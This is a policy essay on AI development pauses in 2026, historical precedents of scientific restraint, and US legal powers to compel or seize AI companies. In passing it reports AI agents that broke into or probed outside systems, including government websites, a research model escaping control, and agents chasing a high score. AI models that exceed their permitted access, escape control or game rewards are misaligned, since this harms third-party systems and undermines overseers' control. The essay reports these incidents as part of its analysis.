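OpenAI's first halt came after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then reviewed the remaining work case by case. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the level of hacking ability defined as critical in its safety rules.

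By August 10, people outside OpenAI knew that it was pausing some of its work on Astra. This may have been the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically because of hacking concerns, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). The same day, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, demanding that they pause AI development. He quoted their own safety pledges and warned that the Senate would act if they didn't pause, according to Stanciuc's *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building* (2026).

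OpenAI announced its two-week pause eight days later. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) raises the question of how much the senator's threat influenced the decision. It probably had little influence, since OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra three days before the letter. If the two weeks were over by August 18, as the past tense in the company's statement suggests, the pause had begun by August 4. The letter may have had more effect on how much OpenAI said publicly.

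In August, the senator who had done most to promote public ownership of AI was upset that the companies were still building it, whereas the prediction of a state-directed race depends on politicians being upset that a company has stopped.

Astra was also a good test of whether a pause would alarm officials into taking control, because OpenAI had said publicly that the model might be extremely good at breaking into computers. The company was rewriting its main security document because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds mostly written in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Officials in Washington who wanted such a model knew that OpenAI might have one. Six weeks later OpenAI still controlled Astra, and on September 28 the company itself announced that it would not release the newest version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety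 concerns.

### September: a pledge, a "hoax" and an accord

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic at the start of September. The next day, according to Lau and colleagues, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which one of its models had reached other organizations' real systems during a hacking test. On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman agreed the same day.

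The two men promised something narrower than a slowdown. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators embedded access, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Neither specified a number of weeks or a limit on capability. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay without making a similar commitment, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated agreement. Of the leading companies, only OpenAI then halted any training that month, and it did so because of an escape.

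David Sacks did not object to one company slowing down by itself, but he answered the next day that Amodei seemed to want rules that would hold back newer rivals. In Garekar's account, Sacks also gave a commercial reason for caution: a company could face enormous product-liability claims if its model enabled a damaging cyberattack. On this view, a halt is something like a carmaker's recall, in that it protects the company from lawsuits and the government has no need to build AI itself.

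Trump was harsher. On September 14 he telephoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and called the fears about AI "a hoax". Huang thinks people exaggerate the risks, and Nvidia would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. On social media Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever asked for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He also told reporters that the United States was leading China in AI and that he wanted to stay ahead.

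Trump's response supports only part of the case for a state-directed race. He saw a slowdown as a way to lose to China, which is the first step in that argument. But he didn't believe in the danger, so he had no safety reason to take AI out of private hands, and he described the companies as businesses about to harm themselves. On September 19 he announced that he would create an "AI Force" and appoint a czar to steward AI development, and he promised in the same post that his administration would not "in any way hinder or stifle the Growth" of the industry.

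OpenAI's research model escaped the day after that post. That month the public also learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, including websites of the American and Australian governments. KQED linked the two stories in its headline, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The incidents gave officials a strong reason to step in, since a company had lost control of its agents twice in one summer and the government was among the targets.

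Officials instead invited OpenAI to the White House. On September 29, with OpenAI's halt still in force, Trump signed the accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. They made no commitment to speed up or slow down training. The White House also unveiled an executive order on what it called super intelligence, the administration's new name for AI.

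This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether Washington would leave out a company that had stopped, and Washington readily included OpenAI. The test was mild because everyone expected the company to resume within days. The accord also wasn't a response to the halt. On September 15, five days before the escape, Garekar had reported that Trump planned to summon AI executives to a meeting. The White House was more likely reacting to Amodei's essay, the run of incidents and an approaching election.

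### Congress, the states and the courts

Congress did little. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. The Senate usually fast-tracks bills by unanimous consent, which a single objection can defeat, so a full vote might have gone differently. Garekar described loose proposals to address biological and nuclear risks or to ban superintelligence, with no firm plan behind them. Democrats and Republicans were arguing about how much to restrain the companies, and these accounts of the month don't mention public money for a faster program.

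OpenAI planned for Congress to remain deadlocked. In a policy statement that month, it said it would work with other frontier developers on voluntary standards, "with or without government support", and argue for international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

State governments were more willing to use legal force. Florida went to court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The case is striking because a Republican-led state sought something close to a compulsory halt at the company that had already halted. California's governor signed two laws on September 9 that set up systems for certifying independent evaluators and registering AI auditors. Lawmakers had introduced both bills in 2025, so OpenAI's actions in the summer of 2026 had little influence on them.

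The sharpest legal reaction to the idea of a joint slowdown was a proposed class action by four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini. They accused OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google of breaking antitrust law by coordinating, though two of those companies had only endorsed Amodei's essay. Someone who pays a monthly fee for a product that keeps improving gets less for the money if the sellers agree to improve it slowly.

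The suit makes a joint pause harder than it looked. Even if the Justice Department declined to prosecute the companies, private plaintiffs could still sue for three times their losses. The companies might therefore need an act of Congress to protect them from liability, and the Congress of September 2026 could pass little legislation. Until a court rules, a chief executive who wants to slow down has a strong reason to do it alone and to say so. Amodei presented Anthropic's November delay as the company's own decision.

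### October and November: a task force and a longer delay

According to the Washington Examiner, Trump announced the promised body on October 4 under a new name, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. It is a task force, and Trump's September post had described its purpose as stewardship of a private industry. A task force can advise and coordinate, but to train a frontier model it would need data centers, skilled staff and a budget for chips.

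Leopold Aschenbrenner expected a state project to begin when officials who read intelligence reports about China also understood what the companies were building, and Clayton's job covers the intelligence reports. If a long pause later alarmed the White House, a proposal for a federal program might still start in Clayton's office. Signs of this would include a request to Congress for computing money or a company's researchers moving to government jobs.

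Other companies were the first to respond to Anthropic's delay. On the day Amodei announced it, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Amodei had promised that Anthropic would not use any model that advances the frontier for research on improving later models until 14 days after training it. Google DeepMind was moving the other way. A day before Amodei's announcement, it had credited AI's help in improving itself for the latest leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin.

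The replaceability argument looks about half right for this period. At least one strong rival kept going and was proud of its speed, while another offered to accept limits. An official who worried about Anthropic's absence in December could still buy from both rivals.

Lotz expected the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and found that calls for new restrictions were building. Amodei asked Congress for a law that would set a minimum standard and let states go further. These are arguments about how strict the rules should be, and a more restrictive Congress would be unlikely to sponsor an AI race.

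### Calls for state ownership, before and after the halts

The table lists the year's most prominent calls for the state to own or run AI companies, or remarks that people have quoted as such calls.

| Date in 2026 | Who, and what they suggested | Reason given | Was a halt part of the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Altman: it might be better if AGI were a government project | An elected government should outrank companies | No |
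| June 1 and 18 | Senator Sanders: the public should own half of the largest AI companies | The public's work trained the models, so it should share the wealth and the power | No |
| June 5 | Trump: the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | A financial share for the public | No |
| September 13 | Amodei: joint governance by a group of democracies | Neither one company nor one government should hold this much power | No, though Amodei urged a slowdown in the same interview |
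| October 30 and November 2 | Ackerman: seize the companies without paying | Owners nobody can trust hold a weapon of mass destruction | No |

Three of the five came before OpenAI's first halt. The later two differ in tone, with fear replacing money as the main theme. The halts may not have caused this change, since Ackerman's case did not depend on them and Amodei had made similar remarks about private control in June.

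Nobody in the table wanted the state to take over because of a halt. After August 18, nobody asked for a faster American program either, not even the commission that had asked for one in 2024, which published a new report in November. The calls that followed the halts were for restraints on the companies.

A list like this can miss things because officials can discuss a state program in classified meetings, and the people most likely to want one work in places that don't publish their opinions. The list also favors famous names. If a dozen obscure congressional staff members became interested in a federal laboratory in September, outsiders would not know yet, but it would matter more than another magazine column.

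### What investors seemed to expect

Few polls or forecasting markets seem to ask specifically about a government-run AGI project. A useful poll would have asked the same question in July and October. A useful market would have to distinguish a state project from a government shareholding, since Trump's June remarks about stakes could otherwise have moved the price without addressing who trains the models.

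Anthropic's share price, available since its shares began trading on November 19, is a rough measure of whether investors expected the government to seize the company. On the day Anthropic announced the delay, its shares rose 15.9 percent to close at $106.45, according to ABC News. If investors had thought the delay added five percentage points to the chance of seizure without payment, that alone should have lowered the price by about 5 percent. Such a large rise makes it unlikely that many investors were thinking about seizure, though other news that day may have pushed the price up and hidden a small effect.

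Investors are also guessing about a different event from the one that worries cautious developers. A state project that left Anthropic out would hurt its shares, but one that paid generously for its models might raise them. The price still suggests that investors did not expect a six-week delay to lead to the company's downfall.

### How much four months can show

The record best fits the prediction that short halts lead to no government project. The prediction that they lead to rules fits second best. Companies signed voluntary commitments and two states acted, but Congress passed no binding federal law on frontier safety, and lawmakers did not base their proposals on a halt. The prediction of a government-run race fits worst. The president wanted to beat China and disliked talk of slowing down, so he could have demanded a federal program, but he promised to leave the industry alone.

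The halts of 2026 were too short to be more than weak evidence about whether a long pause would bring on a state race. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a person gives that a 50 percent chance. Suppose also that the halts had a 20 percent chance of making some senior official call for a state race if a long pause would bring one on, and a 5 percent chance if it wouldn't. Since no senior official made such a call, the person's estimate falls from 50 percent to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.475), or about 46 percent.

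A single call for a government-run project would have been much more informative, raising the estimate from 50 to 80 percent on the same numbers. People who were worried in July can reasonably still be worried now, and those who weren't should reconsider if a cabinet secretary clearly calls for such a project.

The halts also came amid accidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that their models had broken into or probed systems they shouldn't have. Fortune (2026) compared the explanations. Anthropic said its model kept believing it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. Redwood Research, an outside group that examined OpenAI's agents, concluded that they were chasing a high score and had no longer-term scheme. Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to their training environments as a source of the problem. A politician who read this would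 see faulty engineering, which calls for inspectors. The reaction to the same halts could have been much stronger if the agents had turned out to be plotting.

Anthropic's delay avoids that difficulty, but it had been public for only five days by December 5. The two companies made their September pledges within hours of each other, so Trump's reply doesn't show how he would have treated one company that slowed down while its rivals carried on. His objections on September 14 were to an industry asking for rules. The best guide to how he would treat a single company that stopped quietly is his choice to meet with OpenAI in the middle of its halt.

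All of this happened under one president, who distrusts regulation, likes the industry's executives and thinks the danger is exaggerated. A president who believed the warnings might have responded to OpenAI's September escape by sending in officials. A president who was just as eager to beat China but less fond of private business might have looked for a way to replace the company. A new Congress with some new members takes office in January, while Anthropic is deciding whether to extend its delay.

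## Earlier cases in which scientists advised restraint

Nobody has tried a long pause in AI, so the closest evidence of how the US government responds when experts advise restraint comes from older technologies. In 1949 the government's scientific advisers opposed building the hydrogen bomb, and President Truman overruled them within about three months. In 1974 biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms), and the government followed with safety guidelines rather than a crash program.

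### What the hydrogen bomb advisers recommended

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, or splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission bomb to fuse hydrogen atoms, and its power has no natural upper limit. Physicists in the wartime Manhattan Project had the idea in 1942 and called it the Super. After the war the program passed to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, which continued a small effort on the Super. The commission's panel of outside scientists, the General Advisory Committee, had supported that slow work since early 1947. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory during the war, chaired the committee.

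The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, and Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the congressional committee on atomic energy, then demanded a crash program for the hydrogen bomb (the "Super"). *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989), a history of the decision to build it, reports that the advisers turned against the weapon only after these demands.

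The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949), which met on October 29 and 30, records that none of the eight members present would endorse a high-priority program to develop the super bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced", whatever the Soviets did. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge would be safe without inspectors, because a country would have to test the weapon and others could detect the test.

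The majority opposed more than a crash program. At Oppenheimer's 1954 security hearing, a lawyer asked him whether the passage he had signed opposed only a crash program. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes his answer as "No. It opposed the program."

But the advisers wanted to give up only one weapon, not pause all work on nuclear weapons. In the same report they urged the commission to look into making more fissile material, to speed up work on battlefield atomic weapons and to develop fission bombs boosted with a little fusion fuel.

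The scientists objected partly on moral grounds, since the Super was mainly useful for destroying cities. They also doubted that the country needed it. In a letter that Galison and Bernstein describe, Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech, compared its costs with those of fission bombs. The area a bomb destroys grows as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area, and thirty fission bombs could probably do as much damage to any real target. Each Super would use materials and reactor time that could otherwise produce eight fission bombs. After allowing for other costs, DuBridge estimated that the Super would be only two or three times cheaper for the same destruction.

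The hardest question was whether the United States could do without the Super if the Soviets had one. Strauss put it in writing to Henry Smyth, the only physicist among the commissioners. Smyth agreed that the Soviets could probably build one and might well try, but when Strauss asked whether the country could do without it, Smyth wrote, "I don't know." The advisers were also divided. Six thought that a stockpile of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation, but Fermi and Rabi made their restraint depend on the Soviets, which implied that the stockpile might not be enough.

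### What moved Truman

The Atomic Energy Commissioners split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super. In the memorandum their chairman sent to Truman (Lilienthal, 1949, in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*), they agreed that the Soviets could probably develop the bomb in about the same time as the United States, and that matching a determined Soviet effort would require vigorous action at once. The dissenters, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first and build the weapon if that failed.

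Truman was also under heavy pressure to build the hydrogen bomb. McMahon considered the advisers' report "suicidal" and told Truman that disarmament by example smacked of appeasement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviets to have the bomb and the United States not to. Secretary of State Dean Acheson, whom Truman trusted, listened to Oppenheimer and afterward asked a colleague how anyone could persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm by example.

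Acheson, Lilienthal and the secretary of defense jointly recommended to Truman on January 31, 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb proceed, in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. According to *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, Truman said that the United States should never use such weapons but that Soviet behavior left no choice except to make them. He added that a quiet study would have been possible if a senator had not mentioned the bomb in public, and that the excitement forced him to go ahead. Galison and Bernstein judge the decision "virtually inevitable".

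In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) announced that the commission would keep developing every kind of atomic weapon, and that the hydrogen bomb was one of them. In his private order, which was more cautious than the headlines, he asked the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible and left the commission and the Defense Department to settle the scale of the effort.

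The dates don't support the common claim that Klaus Fuchs's spying contributed to this decision. Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had passed atomic secrets to the Soviets, but Truman learned of it the day after the announcement, according to Galison and Bernstein, who reject a later claim that senior officials already knew. The case did affect the next step. On February 24 the secretary of defense asked for an "all-out program", and on March 10 Truman secretly agreed to prepare for production before anyone knew whether the bomb would work. Oppenheimer doubted that Fuchs had known anything useful about the Super, but few officials were willing to rely on his judgment.

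The public was less set on building the bomb than Congress was. In a poll taken around the announcement, 73 percent supported building it, but about half of the respondents wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviets first. By March, 68 percent wanted to seek international control before going ahead. Truman had barred officials and scientific advisers from discussing the subject, and several advisers believed they had lost the argument because of the secrecy.

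This suggests that the advisers' caution did little to hasten the program. Soviet progress had already created the demand, and Truman would very probably have approved the bomb even if the advisers had said nothing. But their report angered the bomb's supporters, who lobbied harder and remembered who had signed it.

### Working around the doubters

Truman couldn't make physicists join the hydrogen bomb program he had ordered. Hans Bethe, one of the leading theorists, told Los Alamos in February 1950 that the weapon was morally wrong and that he would have nothing to do with it. The laboratory's director complained that the coolness of men like Bethe and Oppenheimer was putting off younger recruits. John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who had joined the project, gave up trying to bring colleagues to New Mexico. "I have decided to take the work to the men," he wrote, and he set up a group at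 Princeton, though Richard Feynman still turned him down.

Much of the resistance faded after the Korean War began in June 1950, when Bethe and other holdouts reluctantly agreed to consult. By then the design was the larger problem. Calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, and then by Fermi, indicated that the fusion reaction would die out, and making the fuel for one Super might mean forgoing 100 or more ordinary bombs. Early in 1951 Ulam and Edward Teller, the Super's most persistent advocate, found a way around this by using a fission bomb's radiation to compress the fuel. Oppenheimer called the new design "technically sweet" and supported it.

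Teller still thought Los Alamos was too slow and, with the Air Force's support, pressed for a second laboratory. The commission resisted. According to Hacker (1993), in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, it gave way partly because a site and some staff already existed at an old naval air station in Livermore, California. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, had been using the station for a giant particle accelerator that never worked well. The new laboratory opened in September 1952 with 123 people and a planned budget of $600,000, and its main purpose was to support Los Alamos. Hacker, a historian at Livermore, considers the traditional story, which sets Teller's champions against a complacent commission, partisan and incomplete.

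Los Alamos built the first hydrogen device and tested it successfully that November, about two months after Livermore opened. Newspapers wrongly credited Livermore (Bartman 2023, *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory*), whose first two tests then failed. Livermore had been founded because Los Alamos seemed too slow, but it added little to the first success. It became important later. By 1954 it had more than a thousand staff, and in 1960 the Navy deployed a Livermore warhead small enough for a submarine-launched missile.

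The hydrogen bomb decision is a weaker precedent for overriding cautious experts than it first appears, because the people who advised restraint did not run the laboratory. Most physicists at Los Alamos favored building the bomb. The government already owned the plants and employed most of the staff through contractors, so Truman did not need to seize anything, unlike in 1952, when he tried to take over the steel mills. A refusal by Los Alamos itself would have been much more like a pause by a leading AI company.

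The scientists who advised restraint lost their influence. In 1952 several scientists, including the Nobel laureate Harold Urey, wrote to Truman asking him not to reappoint Oppenheimer, and Teller told the FBI much the same. The terms of Oppenheimer, Conant and DuBridge ended that summer, and Truman didn't renew them. Oppenheimer was also on a State Department panel that tried that year to head off the first hydrogen test but found no support in Washington. In 1954 the commission withdrew his security clearance. A cautious developer has more reason to worry about this loss of influence than about the decision to build the bomb, which the government would probably have made anyway.

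The advisers lost the argument, but they may have been right. In 1975 the subheading of Scientific American's *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* called their opposition "basically correct". The Soviets didn't test a true hydrogen bomb until November 1955, three years after the Americans. Two weeks after its first hydrogen test, the United States also exploded a pure fission bomb forty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, which supports DuBridge's view that fission weapons could serve most of the same purposes. But the majority of the advisers had written that it was "by no means certain" the Soviets would have a hydrogen bomb within a decade, and the Soviets had one in six years.

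### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In 1973 biologists learned to cut genes from one organism and insert them into another, usually a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some worried that an altered strain might escape and infect people. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* describes how the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the government, asked Stanford biochemist Paul Berg to lead a study group.

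Berg's group met at MIT in April 1974 and decided to ask for a halt before anyone had shown that the danger was real. The request covered the experiments they thought most dangerous. Time's *Doomsday* lists these as experiments involving animal tumor viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The letter by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues appeared in *Science* in July with eleven signatures. Two signers, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had helped invent the technique, so the signers were giving up some of their own best experiments.

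Many scientists protested and no law required compliance, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed". It probably helped that the moratorium left most of biology alone, that relatively few laboratories could do the work, and that Berg's group asked for a halt only until an international conference could assess the hazards and work out how to contain them.

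That conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, on the California coast. About 150 people attended, including scientists and lawyers, and they agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* describes the organizers' aim as letting the science proceed without undue risk.

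The US government did not respond to the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments with a crash program. Officials had little reason to, since the halt was short and covered laboratories both in the United States and abroad, so no country seemed to be falling behind. The United States had also given up offensive biological weapons in 1969 and signed a treaty banning them in 1972.

American officials didn't know that the Soviet Union, which had also signed the Biological Weapons Convention, was secretly expanding its biological weapons program and planning to use genetic engineering in it. This is the best reason to hesitate before calling the moratorium a safe precedent. Moscow seems to have made its decision before Berg's letter appeared, so the letter can't have prompted it, and no well-known history seems to argue that the moratorium helped the Soviet program. A seven-month halt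 probably made little difference to a program that ran for almost two decades. But the American response may have been calm partly because the Soviet work was secret. If it had been public in 1974, somebody in Congress would very likely have called the moratorium a gift to Moscow.

### How AI in 2026 compares

| | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–1952 | Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
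| Who controlled the work | The federal government | Universities and research institutes, often with federal grants | Private companies |
| Was a rival known to be racing? | Officials presumed so after the Soviet atomic test | No | Chinese developers are close behind, though their goals are disputed |
| How large did the military use look? | Enormous | Small | Large, especially in hacking |
| How long did restraint last? | The advisers lost after three months, and work never stopped | About seven months, then guidelines | Two weeks, 11 days, and a delay of at least six weeks |

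AI looks much more like the hydrogen bomb in its military use and the rivalry surrounding it. Truman acted on a presumption about Soviet plans, without proof that Moscow was building a hydrogen bomb, so the thin evidence for a Chinese race to AGI would not necessarily stop a president from acting now. American officials can also see Chinese models improving every few months, while in 1949 they had to infer Soviet progress from traces of a single explosion.

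In one important way AI is closer to recombinant DNA than to the hydrogen bomb, because the people who want to hold back can stop the work themselves. Berg's colleagues controlled their own laboratories, as Anthropic and OpenAI control their training runs. Oppenheimer's committee could only give advice, and Truman could reject it without the cooperation of anyone at Los Alamos. A president who wanted to overrule a paused AI company would have to buy it, compel it to resume or replace it, because the government doesn't own it.

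Commercial genetic engineering had hardly begun in 1974, so no one stood to lose a market by observing the moratorium. Boyer helped found Genentech, one of the first companies in the field, only in 1976. AI companies, by contrast, have paying customers and investors, which makes universal restraint harder to achieve.

The moratorium's success depended on everyone joining, and that hasn't happened in AI. Rivals kept training during both of OpenAI's halts. The easiest part for a single company to copy is the planned ending, in which everyone knows beforehand what must happen before work resumes. Anthropic's current delay partly follows this pattern.

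These two cases can't show which of their differences mattered. The hydrogen bomb involved a feared rival, obvious military value and government ownership, while recombinant DNA involved none of these. If the rival was decisive, a long American AI pause looks risky. If government ownership was decisive, the pause looks much safer, because the government doesn't own the AI companies. A case with a feared rival and private owners would help separate these two explanations.

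The cases are also small and easy to misread. Nobody stopped work on the hydrogen bomb, so that case is evidence about unwelcome advice and only indirectly about pauses. The DNA moratorium did halt work, but only on a few kinds of experiment and for seven months. Rebecca Gibbons's warning that nuclear comparisons mislead AI policy applies here too. The hydrogen bomb's only purpose was destruction, whereas an official who halted AI would give up its uses in medical research and office software as well as in weapons.

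## Whether Washington could build AGI without the cautious developers

Truman could order work on the hydrogen bomb because the government already owned the laboratories. A president who wanted a state AGI project today would have to assemble legal powers, public money, chips, electricity, a strong model to start from, and people who know how to train a better one. Companies that had not paused could supply most of this. The cautious developer's model and staff would be harder to replace, because they may be the best available.

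### What the Defense Production Act allows

The Defense Production Act now has three parts, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains. Title I is the compulsory part. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies for companies that expand production. Title VII covers voluntary agreements with industry and a pool of executives who volunteer for government service.

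The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* contains the Title I powers, which work like this:

1. The president decides that a contract is "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Work under it then comes before the supplier's other work.
2. To secure that priority, the president can make anyone "capable" of the work accept the contract and carry it out.
3. Separately, the president can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary. An official could try to use this power to assign chips or whole data centers to a federal program.

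The government routinely uses the priority power, including for software. It has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when it rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must also find that it is scarce and essential, and that defense needs can't be met otherwise without real hardship to other buyers. A president could plausibly make that finding about advanced chips. Hastings-Woodhouse's idea that a state project might crowd out every private training run depends on that finding.

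The Act is also close to expiring. Most of its powers were due to end on September 30, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the text of a stopgap spending law that Trump signed on September 2, moved the date to December 11. As of early December, Congress was still negotiating what would follow. A House bill, which a committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would extend the Act for five years but allow Title I orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. Presidents declare national emergencies fairly freely, so the condition might not restrain one who was determined to race for AGI.

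### Whether an order could restart training

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026 is the closest anyone has come to testing the Act on a frontier developer. Anthropic's contract barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted the contract to allow "any lawful use" and threatened to invoke the Act.

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argues that what the act can compel depends on whether the government wants a product the company already makes. If officials only wanted Claude without the contractual limits, they could argue that it was the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is conclusive, though the act's broad allocation power arguably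 favors the government.

A demand that Anthropic retrain Claude without its safety training would look much more like a demand for a new product. Rozenshtein compares this with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York refused to order in one case. The FBI relied on a weaker law, so the government would start from a better position against an AI company. But the company could also argue that training a model is expression, and that the First Amendment stops the government from compelling it.

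An order to train a model that a company has declined to train would go further than either demand, because the product wouldn't exist yet. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance and rejection of rated orders* (2019) lets a supplier refuse an order for a service it does not perform, or for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years, which might describe an unreleased research model. A supplier also must not accept a delivery date it can't meet, and has to offer the earliest date it can. A paused company might offer a date that falls after its safety work.

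The Commerce Department can override these exceptions. If it did, the dispute would be about what the Act itself allows. The government's best argument is that the president can compel anyone "capable" of the work, and a company that trained a frontier model last year is obviously capable of training another. The Act's definition of services also includes developing critical technology. Some federal agencies already interpret the Act as allowing the government to force companies to supply things they don't ordinarily make.

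James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, replies that Congress would have needed to state such a power clearly. The Supreme Court has recently been skeptical when presidents claim vast powers under vague laws, as when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. A simpler objection is that the power to compel a contract exists to put the government's orders ahead of other customers', and a company that has stopped training has no other training work to put them ahead of.

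The government would probably win in court if it demanded priority access to models already on sale, and would probably lose if it ordered a new frontier model, although no court has ruled on either question for AI. A company that received an order would most likely comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and within days ask a judge to block the order.

Winning in court might not help the government much. Training a frontier model involves thousands of judgments about data, rewards and whether a run has gone wrong. A judge could tell whether a factory had delivered 500 trucks, but would struggle to tell whether a research team was stalling or being careful.

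The threat of an order can still work without a court. Baker notes that having a power available sometimes gives officials enough leverage, but it wasn't enough in February, when Anthropic held out. By that Friday the administration had apparently decided against using the Act and chosen the supply-chain label and a government-wide ban instead, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

### Seizing the company

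Ackerman's plan to seize the companies without payment can't rely on the Defense Production Act, which no longer allows any seizure. The Act's original Title II authorized the president to requisition property and facilities, but Congress let it lapse on June 30, 1953, according to testimony from the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Constitution also requires the government to pay for private property it takes.

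Before that, the government had seized many private businesses where production had stopped or was about to stop. In June 1941 President Roosevelt sent soldiers to reopen North American Aviation's struck aircraft plant in Inglewood, California. In 1943 Congress gave the president explicit wartime power to take over struck plants and mines. In 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of the company's offices after he defied a federal labor order.

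These seizures could restore production because most of the people involved were willing to do the work. Strikers wanted better pay or recognition for their union, and many went back once the government was in charge. The existing managers usually kept running the plant. At a paused AI company, the managers themselves would have stopped the work, and many of the researchers might agree with them. Officials could remove the chief executive, as they removed Avery, but it is harder for a laboratory to train a model without its researchers than for a shop to keep selling without its chairman.

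The steel case of 1952 limited the president's power to seize private companies. On April 8, during the Korean War and hours before a steelworkers' strike was due to begin, Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running them for the government. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled on June 2, by six votes to three, that neither the Constitution nor any law gave Truman this power. Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize struck plants in 1947. The Defense Production Act still allowed requisitions in 1952, but the government had called the procedure too cumbersome for the emergency. After the ruling, the workers struck for more than seven weeks.

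A president who seized a paused AI company without Congress's approval would have a weaker case than Truman, who was at war and wanted only to keep existing mills running. The Selective Service Act of 1948 might help, since it still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces. But Congress would first have to authorize buying the model, and a court would have to decide whether an untrained model counts as an article.

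Congress could pass a new seizure law, since *Youngstown* restricts presidents who act alone, but taking over the companies would be very expensive. In June, Sanders's office valued a half stake in the largest AI companies at $7 trillion, which implies a total of $14 trillion, or more than 40 percent of annual US output. Taking over one cautious developer would cost far less, but it might not be worth the money if half the researchers then quit.

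### What the June order proved

The government has found it much easier to stop an AI company. The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026, used export controls to cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic withdrew both models, probably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality, and they became available again on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

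Export law was well suited to this because a company complies by not doing something. Officials can check compliance by trying to use the model, and they don't need anyone at the company to be enthusiastic. An order to train a model would require the company to act and its staff to be enthusiastic, and officials couldn't check compliance by trying to use the model. So although the June order is good evidence that Washington can impose a pause, it provides almost no evidence that Washington can end one.

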